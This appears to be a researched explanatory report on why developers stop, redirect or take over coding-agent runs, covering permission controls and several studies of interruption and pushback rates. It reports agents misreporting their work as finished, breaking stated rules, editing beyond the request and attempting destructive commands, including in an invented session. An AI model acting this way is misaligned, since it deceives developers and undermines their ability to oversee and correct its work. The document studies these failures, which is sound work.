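# Why developers interrupt, redirect or abandon coding agent runs

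## How a coding agent run works and how a developer can stop it

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by calling tools in a loop to read and edit files, run commands and check the results. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The developer writes a request in ordinary language, and the agent may take dozens of steps before it returns anything. Before it finishes, the developer may stop it, correct it, undo its work, do the rest themselves or leave. Their reasons include a misread request, a dangerous command, a long wait and a change of mind. Only some of these reasons indicate a problem with the agent, and a session log can show that the developer intervened without showing why.

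### From request to report

A language model by itself can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions on the developer's machine and feeds the results back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Each result goes into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and the model chooses its next tool call based on that text, so the order of steps is not scripted in advance. On a larger task, the agent may write a plan first.

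The run ends with a report in which the agent tells the developer what it did. The agent also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges the task complete or needs more context. The developer has not yet checked the agent's account of its work at this point.

A *turn* is the work an agent does between receiving a developer's message and stopping. A *session* is a series of turns in one conversation. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the reference for the interface between Codex and programs such as its VS Code extension, calls a session a "thread" and divides each turn into items, such as a message, a command or a file change. Each turn, command and file change ends with a status. Claude Code and Codex both keep the history in a text file on the developer's machine, with one record per line.

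When a long session nearly fills the context window, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads in every session.

### Permissions and plans

A *permission prompt* is an agent's request for approval before it performs an action; OpenAI calls it an approval request. *Auto-approve* is a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time, and products offer several levels of it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the developer before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A looser mode allows file edits and common file commands, such as `mv` and `rm`, without a prompt if they stay inside the working directory.

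Auto mode removes the routine prompts. A second model, the classifier, reviews most actions and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text that the agent has read. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode unless a setting or an organisation's configuration prevents it. The prompts return after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of pausing to ask clarifying questions.

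Codex also has a default called Auto, but its permissions depend on location. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the agent may read, edit and run commands inside the working directory, but must ask before it touches anything outside or uses the network.

With settings like these, the developer often gets a first chance to object only after the action has started or finished. If a session's log shows no refusals, the developer may have agreed with everything, or no prompt may ever have appeared.

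In *plan mode*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, then waits for approval before it changes code. In Claude Code, the developer can approve the plan and have Claude carry it out in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or keep planning and tell Claude what to change. The developer can also edit the plan in a text editor.

### Ways to step in

Vendors revise these controls often. This section describes Claude Code's controls as of autumn 2026, Codex's as of April and May, and those of Copilot's command-line version as of June.

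Rejecting a plan wastes the least work, because the agent has not yet edited any source code. The time the agent spent reading and planning is lost, but what it read stays in the conversation for the next attempt. Codex logs a proposed plan as its own type of item, and the developer's objection follows as a message.

When a developer refuses an action at a permission prompt, only the proposed command or edit is blocked, and everything the agent did earlier stays in place. Codex records refusals unusually clearly. Its log shows the proposed command with a final status of "declined", whereas a command that ran and broke ends as "failed". A refusal alone gives the agent little information about what to do instead. According to GitHub, Copilot lets the developer attach feedback to a refusal. The feedback makes the refusal a *redirection*, which is an instruction that changes the agent's approach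 or task because of what the agent has done.

Developers can also redirect the agent by typing while it works. In Claude Code, pressing Enter queues the message. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Claude receives it within the same turn, once the tool calls then running have finished. If the agent has just started a four-minute test suite, the correction can take four minutes to arrive. Pressing Ctrl+Enter avoids this wait. Claude Code then moves a running shell command to the background and passes the message on, but if the work cannot move, or Claude is only writing a response, it interrupts the turn. In Codex, Enter adds the message to the current turn and Tab holds it for the next one. Copilot treats everything typed during a task as steering and has no separate queue.

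A message of this kind leaves the work in progress intact and changes only what the agent does next. Codex adds the message to the running turn without marking the start of a new one, so a researcher who searches a log for corrections only at the start of turns will miss it.

An *interruption* is when the developer stops the agent before it has finished its turn. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call. Claude Code then sends any queued messages immediately, or waits for the next instruction if there are none. Changes the agent has already made stay in place. If it had renamed a function in three files out of five, the code now contains both names and may not run.

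When a developer stops a turn in Codex, it ends with the status "interrupted" rather than "completed" or "failed". A failed turn includes an error, such as a context window overflow or an exceeded usage limit, which distinguishes breakdowns from deliberate stops. An interrupted turn includes no such explanation. For Claude Code, Anthropic's guide describes a log of every message, tool use and result but does not specify how a stop appears there.

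The stop also has to reach the server that runs the model. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, take the case of a developer who tells an agent, midway through an API change, to keep the existing API and alter only the implementation. Cancelling the old request does not recall output already waiting in a buffer, and the processor may have to finish a batch of work it has begun. If the server then starts the new request from nothing, the main delays add up to

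$$T_{abort} = T_{tail} + T_{full}$$

where $T_{tail}$ is the time until the old computation reaches a point at which the server can halt it, and $T_{full}$ is the time the model needs to process the whole revised context. Most of that context, the repository, is the same as before. A server that has kept the earlier computation can skip much of the second term, and Zhang and colleagues designed their system to hand that computation over safely. Without such reuse, a one-sentence correction can cost a full rereading.

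Once the turn is over, the developer objects through *pushback*, a message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that the work fails. No tool call is waiting for an answer and the edits are already in the files, so the agent has to overwrite its own code. The log records pushback as an ordinary message at the start of a new turn, so somebody has to read it to know that it is an objection. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, uses an LLM judge to identify pushback. The judge is a language model whose labels are checked against human ones. It reads the conversation up to that message and labels the message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or no pushback. *SWE-chat* counts interruptions separately.

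A developer can also roll back the agent's work. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at each prompt, and pressing Esc twice on an empty input line lets the developer restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic says checkpoints cover edits that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. A file that the agent deleted with `rm` can therefore stay deleted unless git or a backup has a copy. Checkpoints also usually don't cover changes made by subagents, the helper agents to which Claude hands parts of a task, and they can't undo actions on a remote database or a live deployment.

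Copilot's command-line version takes a snapshot of the workspace at each prompt, and GitHub says developers can return to it by pressing Esc twice or using `/undo`. In Codex, pressing Esc twice opens an earlier message for editing and forks the conversation from there, but the developer restores the files separately through git. Programs that embed Codex can also drop the last few turns from the model's context, which adds a rollback marker to the log but doesn't change the files.

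The files and the conversation can therefore stop matching. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, which covers the same mechanism in the company's developer kit, explains that restoring files leaves the conversation unchanged, so the model's context still describes edits that no longer exist. The restore points are also coarse, because they are set at the prompts and a single turn may contain dozens of steps. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a prototype designed to get around this. It displays the run as a trace of steps, and the developer can fork the run at the step that went wrong, give a correction there and keep the good work before it.

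In a *takeover*, the developer reverts, repairs or finishes the work by hand. This happens in an editor or in git, mostly outside the agent's view. The session log may contain no sign of it, but the commits contain evidence. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions from developers who had installed a tool by Entire.io, which links each session to the commits it led to and marks every line as human or agent work. They record a human overwrite when the developer changed the agent's code directly, and a human deletion when the developer left it out of the commit.

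*Abandonment* means that the developer gives up on a run or its output and does not use it. There is no button for this, so the log just ends, as it does when a satisfied developer closes the terminal. Codex unloads any session that has had no connected program and no activity for 30 minutes, whatever the outcome. Both Codex and Claude Code also let the developer reopen an old session later, so even a long period of inactivity is weak evidence of abandonment. Abandoned work can also be missing from a dataset. Baumann and colleagues caution that their success ratings apply only to the sessions they captured, and they calculate how far the average would fall if various shares of additional sessions had been abandoned.

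### An invented session

In a hypothetical session, a developer who maintains a booking site turns on plan mode in Codex and asks for a button that exports bookings as a spreadsheet file. The agent reads the code and proposes a plan that adds an outside library. She rejects the plan and asks for an export that uses only the language's standard library. The agent proposes a second plan that does this, and she tells it to go ahead.

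A few minutes into the third turn, she notices that the agent is writing dates with the month first. She types that the year should come first and presses Enter. The agent picks up the message without ending its turn and changes the format. Once the export works, it begins to reorganise the booking form, which she never asked for, so she stops the turn. The export is good but the form is half rewritten, so she restores the form with git, corrects one column heading by hand and commits the result.

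The log of this session contains three turns. Two are marked "completed", and each contains a plan. The third contains two messages from the developer and ends "interrupted", with nothing after it. A count of turns does not include her correction about the dates, and the takeover does not appear in the log at all. From the log alone, she seems to have given up on the run. But the repository contains a working export, nearly all of it written by the agent. She overwrote the heading and deleted a block of code where the new form would have been.

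## How often developers stop agents and how researchers learn why

Developers who use Claude Code interrupt it in about 4.5 to 9% of turns, depending on the group of users. They object far more often after a turn ends. In *SWE-chat*, the public collection of sessions described above, developers push back after nearly 46% of turns. Neither figure measures how often the agent fails or shows why developers interrupted or objected, so researchers have to infer the reasons from the surrounding conversation or ask developers afterwards.

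### Four studies

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has by far the most data on interruptions, taken from Claude Code records from late 2025 and early 2026. To find out why people stop the agent, the researchers sampled 500,000 interruptions and had Claude examine each one together with the session around it. Claude then grouped related reasons, and the researchers merged some of the groups by hand and edited their names. The most common reason on the resulting short list was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

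*SWE-chat* is much smaller, but outsiders can read the sessions. Baumann and colleagues base their current results on the September 2026 version, which has almost 18,000 sessions and about 229,000 developer messages. The sessions come from 589 developers and more than 700 public repositories, and about 69% are from Claude Code. Interruptions are easy to count because the log contains a standard line wherever the user interrupted a request, but the pushback count depends on the LLM judge.

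In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for *misalignment episodes*, which they define as breakdowns between developer and agent that are visible when the developer corrects or pushes back on the agent. Of the sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports agent conversations as text files, which some developers publish on GitHub with their code. The other 5,785 came from the April release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent.

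Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to read each session as a whole and list possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. It listed 29,896 in total. The researchers inspected 100 of these and found two recurring mistakes. Sometimes the model listed an agent's action as a problem although the developer had not complained. At other times it listed a failure that the log could not establish, such as a missing edit that might have been made outside the recorded text. A second pass by the same model removed unsupported records and left 16,118 episodes, 54% of the original list. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode by what went wrong, why, what effect it had and how it ended.

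In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents, and reported the results in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Half of the respondents used agents daily, and 79% named Claude Code among the agents they used most. To explain why they stepped in, respondents could choose several reasons from a list.

### Rates and denominators

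| What the researchers measured | Result | Population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions by new users | about 5% of turns | Claude Code users with around 10 sessions | Anthropic |
| Interruptions by experienced users | about 9% of turns | Claude Code users with many more sessions | Anthropic |
| Interruptions | 4.5% of turns | Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, September version | Baumann and colleagues |
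| Pushback | 45.7% of turns | The same sessions | Baumann and colleagues |
| Misalignment episodes, command line | 5.1 per 100 turns | Sessions from SpecStory and *SWE-chat* | Tang and colleagues |
| Misalignment episodes, code editors | 13.2 per 100 turns | Sessions from SpecStory | Tang and colleagues |
| Watching the output and intervening when needed | 57% of developers | Survey respondents | Wu and colleagues |

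In *SWE-chat*, interruptions and pushback together affect 50.2% of turns. Tang and colleagues quote older figures in their introduction, from the April 2026 release, with interruptions in 5% of turns and pushback in 41%. The September figures supersede these.

The rise from 41% to 45.7% is weak evidence that developers have become harder to please. Between the two releases, sessions more than tripled, repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. In the September data, Baumann and colleagues found both rates fairly stable from January to September.

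The average rate of pushback also depends on the mix of tasks. Pushback reached 74% among messages about an application's visual interface. It was equally high for debugging the records that a version-control tool keeps, but 61% of the messages in that group came from a single repository, Entire.io's own. A collection with more interface work would have a higher average even if developers and agents behaved the same way.

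The *SWE-chat* interruption rate of 4.5% is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, which is a little surprising because people who install a tool to log their agent sessions are unlikely to be beginners. But Anthropic's rates cover everyone who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, whereas *SWE-chat* covers open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions. Turns are also shorter in *SWE-chat*, with a median of about 20 seconds compared with about 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so developers have less time to interrupt them. If the chance of a stop were the same small amount in every second of work, halving the length of a turn would roughly halve the share of turns interrupted. Neither study separates the effect of turn length from the effects of the other differences.

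The widest gap is between the rates of pushback and misalignment episodes. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions. More than two-thirds of those sessions came from *SWE-chat*, whose April release showed pushback in 41% of turns. Much of the gap comes from what the two teams count. The *SWE-chat* judge labels each message separately, so a developer who reports the same bug four times adds four to the total. Tang and colleagues write one record per breakdown and told their model to leave out doubtful cases.

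*SWE-chat* also instructs its judge to count changes of mind as corrections, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A developer who writes that may have no complaint about the agent, so the 45.7% includes both objections to the agent's work and new decisions by the developer.

### Why an interruption rate is not a failure rate

Suppose two developers each give an agent ten tasks. For each developer, the agent attempts one harmful command in each of two tasks. The first developer reads every permission prompt and refuses both commands. The second has auto-approve switched on, sees the commands start and presses Esc each time. If refusals at a prompt do not count as interruptions, the first developer's interruption rate is zero and the second's is 20%, even though the agent performed equally badly for both.

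Anthropic attributes experienced users' higher interruption rate to how they supervise the agent. Beginners tend to approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. The agent may therefore work just as well for experienced users, or better, even though they interrupt it more often.

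Anthropic's data cannot rule out other explanations. The company notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and interruptions in its data become more common as tasks get more complex. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to intervene. Selection could also contribute, since people who reach hundreds of sessions are those who found the tool worth keeping.

People who approve every step can still miss problems, even if they rarely interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some beginners may interrupt rarely because they approve mistakes without checking them closely.

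Product defaults also affect how often developers stop agents. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for manual approval unless the user changed the setting. Auto mode is now the default and removes most of those prompts. The February rates may therefore not reflect current use well, even if the agent's error rate has not changed.

Many interruptions also occur at a point meant for developers to raise objections. Baumann and colleagues found that the last tool call before 14.7% of interruptions was the one that ends plan mode, which makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. They interpret these stops as developers redirecting the agent after reading its plan and before it changes any code. A developer who rejects a plan may have found a serious misunderstanding, or may have realised from the plan that they wanted something else. Plan mode worked as intended in both cases, but the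 log still contains an interruption.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Anthropic estimates that the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These per-session figures are not directly comparable with the per-turn rates. A session with fewer turns would probably have fewer interventions even if the agent were no better.

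An agent can also fail without being interrupted, for example by finishing quickly and reporting success despite leaving a bug. The developer may find the bug a minute later and push back, or find it a week later and fix it without returning to the session.

### How reliable the reasons are

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used Claude to classify why people had interrupted it. The published list includes some unflattering reasons, such as slowness, but outsiders cannot check it against the sessions. Privacy rules also kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, though they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible. The five published reasons for interruptions cover 68% of the sample, leaving almost a third without a published reason.

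*SWE-chat* tests the judge more directly. Two members of the team independently sorted 90 messages into the judge's four categories and agreed on 89% of them. They settled their differences and added ten more messages to make a reference set of 100. The judge, a small open-weight model called Qwen3.5-9B, matched the reference label 67% of the time, or 79% when the question was only whether a message was pushback. GPT-5.4 scored 74% and 83%, but Baumann and colleagues chose the smaller model because reading the whole preceding session for every message is expensive.

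A judge with 79% accuracy can still produce a good estimate of the overall rate if its mistakes cancel out. The relation is

$$p_{observed} = p_{true} + f_{+} - f_{-}$$

where $f_{+}$ is the share of messages that the judge wrongly labels as pushback and $f_{-}$ is the share of messages whose pushback it misses. In the reference set, the two kinds of error add up to 21%. If the judge errs equally often in the full collection, and all its errors are false alarms, the true pushback rate is about a quarter. If they are all misses, it is about two-thirds. The real errors presumably include both kinds, so these are outer limits, but the accuracy figure by itself does not support the decimal place in 45.7%.

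The judge's instructions make false alarms likely for some messages. When uncertain, the judge should lean toward pushback if the message contains words such as "undo", "wrong" or "never mind", and away from it if the message reads like an ordinary next step. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value. The interruption rate does not have this problem, because the log marks interruptions explicitly.

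Other judgments about the *SWE-chat* sessions are similarly uncertain. The judge that sorts developers into types, such as those who change their goal midway, matched the human labels 69% of the time. For ratings of how successful a session was, agreement between judge and humans was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the two human raters was only 0.50, so people also disagree about what counts as a successful session.

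Tang and colleagues checked their pipeline in stages. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final episodes and accepted 93% as genuine. They also read 30 sessions to see whether the model had missed anything and rated its completeness 1.77 out of 2 on average. To test the labels, two researchers labeled 100 episodes independently and then agreed on a reference label for each.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the question. It matched the reference 96% of the time on whether the conversation showed that the problem had been resolved, 84% on what had gone wrong, 72% on the cause (95% confidence interval 63 to 80%) and 64% on the severity of the damage. Causes are hard for people to judge too, and the two researchers had agreed on only 65% of them before they talked.

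The labels for cause also depend on how the researchers prompt the model. When Tang and colleagues used a separate prompt for each kind of label, instead of one prompt for all of them, the model assigned the same cause as before in only 61% of 500 test episodes. In about 27% of all episodes, it could not identify a cause from the log. Their data are therefore better evidence of what developers objected to than of why the agent did it, and small differences in how often each cause appears may result from the labelling method.

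The choice of model seems to matter less for finding episodes. The researchers reran the whole process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, which found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4. The broad distribution of problems was also similar.

Even an accurate judge can only label what is in the log, and a developer who fixes a small bug in the editor leaves no complaint there. Tang and colleagues point out that this affects some categories more than others. Developers tend to complain when the agent breaks a rule or does unrequested work, but they often repair a minor coding error without comment. Coding errors are probably more common than their share of the episodes suggests. The commit records in *SWE-chat* show some of these unreported repairs, but not why developers made them.

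A survey can cover these cases because developers know about repairs and decisions that they never typed into a session, but their answers depend on what they remember. Wu and colleagues asked about the past month, or the most recent typical month of work, to limit memory errors. Even so, a developer who stepped in dozens of times that month may remember a deleted file better than a string of minor corrections.

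The survey's percentages are also shares of developers, while Anthropic's are shares of interruptions. Wu and colleagues report that 65% of developers intervene because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. A developer who did so once counts as much as one who does so every day, whereas frequent users contribute more to Anthropic's percentages. The most common reason in the survey therefore may not be the reason for most stops.

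Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of the 583 survey responses they received. Valid respondents could receive six dollars. Basic checks removed 122 responses, including duplicates, incomplete forms and five from self-identified bots or language models. The researchers then removed 251 that were completed too quickly and seven more after reading the answers, including one with a reply that began "A strong survey response would be:". They acknowledge that some fraudulent answers may remain and that the time cutoff may have excluded genuine ones. The main results were in the same direction for respondents recruited through social media and through Prolific, a paid survey platform, which makes it less likely that the screening created them. The survey covered only current users, so it excluded developers who had stopped using agents altogether.

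### Telemetry from other vendors

Comparable stop rates from other vendors are hard to find. The largest public analysis of another product, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, covers a week of GitHub Copilot use in June 2026. Its sample of 13.5 million sessions and 95.1 million turns is far larger than that of any of the four studies above. The researchers collected technical data such as times, token counts, tool names and whether each call succeeded, but no prompt text, so they could not tell whether a developer's next message was a complaint or a new task.

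Their data do contain one indirect sign of dissatisfaction, a change of model, which occurs in about 6.4% of sessions. Before a switch, 36% of calls had not succeeded, compared with 8% normally. But Copilot can also switch models by itself, mainly when the current one reaches a usage limit. Among users who turned off automatic selection and chose their own model, 51% of switches were to a stronger one. Some of these users were presumably unhappy with the previous result, and others may have had a harder task next.

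Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one "interruption", which is a prompt asking the developer to decide after a classifier has blocked an action and the agent has not found another way to proceed. The figure does not count developers stopping the agent, so it is not a stop rate.

Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 more Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study focuses on the kinds of work people do with the agent, how they divide decisions with it and whether they succeed. A success rate is a closer measure of failure than an interruption rate, but it does not explain why a developer stopped a particular run.

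A smaller public dataset covers Codex. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released records of 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 users, including sessions from the researchers' own daily work. To protect privacy, they removed the text of the messages but kept the times and lengths. Their way of counting steps hides some redirections. A correction typed while the agent is working reaches the model together with the next tool result, so they count that step as started by a tool. They don't count a message as a step if it leads to no further model call, as when a developer types a last complaint and closes the terminal.

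## The reasons, classified

Anthropic, Wu and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues each sorted developers' reasons for stepping in. In all three lists, the largest group concerns work that departs from what the developer wanted. The lists otherwise differ a good deal, partly because the researchers counted different things. Anthropic's list also includes reasons that involve no failure by the agent, which account for almost a fifth of the interruptions in its data.

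### Three lists side by side

Tang and colleagues categorize symptoms, their word for the ways an agent's work diverged from what the developer instructed or intended. A dash means that a study has no headline figure for that row.

| Reason | Anthropic: share of interruptions | Wu and colleagues: share of developers | Tang and colleagues: share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing technical context or corrections | 32% | — | — |
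| Misunderstood task or wrong direction | — | 65% | 27% |
| Wrong or overcomplicated approach | — | 54% | included in the 27% above |
| Wrong diagnosis of the code or the problem | — | — | 12% |
| More changed than requested | — | 51% | 10% |
| Stated rule or limit broken | — | — | 38% |
| About to modify files it should not touch | — | 35% | — |
| About to run a risky or destructive command | — | 34% | — |
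| Faulty code | — | — | 18% |
| Malformed command or tool call | — | — | 3% |
| False report about its own work | — | — | 23% |
| Slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | — | — |
| Developer had enough help to proceed | 7% | — | — |
| Developer wanted to take the next step | 7% | — | — |
| Developer changed the requirements | 5% | — | — |

The rows match only roughly because Anthropic's largest group (32%) is broad enough to contain most of the failures in the other two columns. It includes both developers who supply context, such as which database the company uses, and developers who correct a mistake, such as an edit to the wrong database.

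The survey and the session study also classify the reasons differently. In a *constraint violation*, the agent breaks a rule the developer has stated. In *scope overreach*, the agent does more than was requested but breaks no stated rule. An unrequested edit to the payment code is a constraint violation if the developer told the agent to leave that code alone, and scope overreach otherwise. The survey option about files the agent should not touch covers both.

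Some of the gaps come from timing. Developers usually discover false reports and faulty code after the turn, when they can push back but it is too late to interrupt, so both appear among the misalignment episodes. In the survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, but they reported this in answer to a question about recurring problems, not as a reason for intervening.

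Slowness, by contrast, can lead a developer to press Esc even if the agent is doing exactly what the developer asked. Tang and colleagues recorded only departures from instructions or intentions, so they have no category for slowness. However, the survey did list excess time or budget and repeated unsuccessful actions as reasons for intervening, in addition to the five in the table.

The mix of symptoms also varies by product. Stated rules account for 49% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32% in code editors. Faulty code accounts for 8% in command-line sessions and 23% in code editors. Anthropic's figures cover only Claude Code, which Tang and colleagues class as a command-line agent, so the command-line shares are the closer comparison.

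Doubtful episodes have little effect on these shares. When Tang and colleagues kept only the episodes their model had marked as high-confidence, about 94% of them, every category's share changed by less than one percentage point. The labelling prompt has more effect. The rerun with separate prompts changed many of the cause labels and left the symptoms unchanged in 75% of episodes.

### What the percentages count

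A formula shows how far apart Anthropic's shares of interruptions and the survey's shares of developers can lie. Suppose that developer $i$ stops the agent $n_i$ times in a month, and that $n_{ir}$ of those stops are for reason $r$. Among $N$ developers, the two shares are

$$\text{share of stops} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ir}}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad \text{share of developers} = \frac{\text{number of developers with } n_{ir} \geq 1}{N}$$

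The share of developers who stop the agent for a given reason at least once can be far larger than the share of stops made for that reason. If each of a developer's $k$ stops has the same independent chance $q$ of being for that reason, the chance that at least one of them is equals $1-(1-q)^k$. If a developer stops the agent 20 times in a month and each stop has a 5% chance of being for a risky command, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. With the same 20 stops, the survey's 34% for risky commands could arise even if they caused only about 2% of stops.

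The figure of 20 stops is an assumption, and the survey doesn't report how often respondents intervened. Respondents may also have ticked only the reasons that seemed typical. Wu and colleagues point out that an unticked reason may still have occurred. Even so, the calculation shows that 65% of developers and 32% of interruptions are estimates of different quantities.

The shares within each study cannot be added together, because survey respondents could choose more than one reason and a session episode could have more than one symptom. The five survey shares add up to 239%, so the average respondent chose at least two reasons. In the session study, 70% of episodes have one symptom and nearly all the rest have two, so the shares total about 131%. Misread intent and scope overreach together cover about 33% of episodes, less than the 37% their shares add up to, because 39% of the overreach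 episodes are also labeled as misread intent.

Anthropic's list has the opposite problem, because its five groups add up to only 68%. If these are the five most common, no other group can be larger than about 5%, so the remaining 32% must consist of at least six more groups or of interruptions that Claude could not classify.

Anthropic's list does not include destructive commands or unrequested changes, but this does not show that they rarely lead to interruptions. They could be among the corrections or in the unpublished third, or developers may have refused the action at a permission prompt before there was anything to interrupt.

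### Stops without a failure

Developers can stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Three of Anthropic's published reasons seem to fit this description: the developer had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or changed the requirements (5%). Together they account for 19% of all interruptions and 28% of those with a published reason. Depending on what is in the unpublished third, such reasons could account for 19% to 51% of all interruptions. Some cases in the largest group (32%) are similar, since an agent is not at fault for lacking a fact that it was not given and could not have looked up.

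A developer may stop a run because the agent has already helped enough. For example, a developer asks the agent to deal with a failing login. The agent reads the code, mentions that the session expires after one minute instead of sixty, and starts writing a fix with new tests. She only needed to know the cause, so she presses Esc and changes the number herself rather than wait for the rest.

Many requests to coding agents could end this way. Baumann and colleagues found that 18.2% of developer messages in *SWE-chat* ask the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, the most common specific kind of request. In a quarter of sessions, the developer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as understanding the code, debugging and version control. These figures don't count interruptions, but they show that an agent can be useful without any of its code reaching a commit.

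A stop of this kind can look like a failure in the log. *SWE-chat* rates session success with a model instructed to weigh the ending heavily and to treat abandoning a task midway as a bad sign. One of the most common patterns the researchers found in the 50 lowest-rated sessions was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful. Many of those developers were presumably dissatisfied, but a developer who left after getting the answer from the agent's first few steps would produce a similar record.

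Some developers stop an agent because they want to take the next step themselves, such as manual testing, deployment or committing. Agents often do some of this work unless stopped. In *SWE-chat*, when a turn ends naturally, its last tool calls are most often git or GitHub commands, which typically commit or push the result. A developer who prefers to read the changes before committing them therefore has a reason to stop the agent near the end of a turn, when the useful work is already done.

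Preferences of this kind also affect whether developers use an agent at all. Wu and colleagues asked respondents when they choose to work without one. Of those respondents, 59% did so when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, 51% when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task itself. If a developer takes over halfway through a run for this last reason, the takeover looks like a matter of preference but is partly a judgment of the agent.

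Evidence from web browsing suggests that some people habitually finish tasks themselves. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates websites. They measured how often and when each person intervened, how many steps the person took compared with the agent, and the share of interventions after which the agent acted again (the handback rate). They then grouped the participants into four styles. "Takeover" participants intervened rarely and late, and usually kept control until the task was done. "Collaborative" participants intervened earlier and consistently handed control back.

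The study divided 20 participants into four groups, so each style is based on only a few people. It also looked at browsing, which differs from programming. Some participants said they took control because the agent struggled with drop-down menus or captchas, and others said they did so to prevent a mistake that they could not undo. A late takeover can therefore reflect a personal habit, a weakness in the agent or a lack of trust. The handback rate would be easy to calculate for coding sessions too, and it would at least separate developers who stop the agent to correct it from those who stop it to carry on alone.

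### Correcting how and changing what

Among the reasons for stopping a run that don't involve a failure by the agent, changed requirements are the hardest to identify, because developers can use the same words to correct the agent and to change their minds. "Use a dropdown instead" may mean that the agent ignored the design, or that the developer has seen the result and now prefers something else.

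The user types in *SWE-chat* help separate the two. Baumann and colleagues had an LLM judge read a timeline of each session and assign the developer to one of four types. An *expert nitpicker* keeps the same goal and gives precise corrections. A *vague requester* gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent. A *mind changer* shifts the goal or reverses earlier requirements during the session. *Other* covers sessions that are too short to judge or fit none of these descriptions.

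The judge's instructions distinguish correcting how the agent carries out a stable goal from revising the goal itself. In one of the published examples, a developer first wants to hide a command in a command-line tool and later decides to remove it. The agent may have hidden the command correctly, but the developer now wants something different. If the developer had instead complained that the hidden command still appeared in the help text, that would have been a correction, because the goal would not have changed.

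Expert nitpickers are the most common type. They account for 36.7% of vibe-coding sessions, in which the agent writes at least 99% of the committed code. Mind changers account for 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others, or between 6 and 7% overall, since 41% of sessions are vibe coding. By these labels, far more developers refine a stable goal than replace it.

The exact share of mind changers is uncertain because the judge mislabels many sessions, and a modest number of errors could considerably change the share of such a small category. Even the two human annotators agreed on the type in only 79% of the sessions they both read. The judge also labels each session by its dominant pattern and has instructions not to give too much weight to one incident, so a developer who changes a requirement once during an afternoon of small corrections still counts as a nitpicker. The share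 of sessions with at least one change of mind is therefore probably higher than 6 or 7%.

The types describe sessions rather than developers. A developer's most common type matched an individual session about three-quarters of the time on average. The same person may know exactly what a familiar module should do but have only a vague idea for a new one.

Other researchers have tried to make the distinction message by message, which the *SWE-chat* pushback judge does not do. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions. Its labelling instructions count a redirection as pushback only if the developer changes course because of what the agent did, and not if she supplies information the agent could not have had or gives the next step after the agent has finished. But the instructions also count every interruption as pushback, so the developer who stopped the agent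 because she already had her answer would be labelled as pushing back.

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) has a scheme that fits this problem better. Its labelling model classifies the developer's message separately from the agent's behaviour. The model normally has to give the message just one label, which might be a change of direction, a clarification, a correction or a request to update version control. Possible problems with the agent, such as a misunderstood intention or a risky action, are on another list. A message can therefore be labelled a change of direction without implying that the agent did anything wrong.

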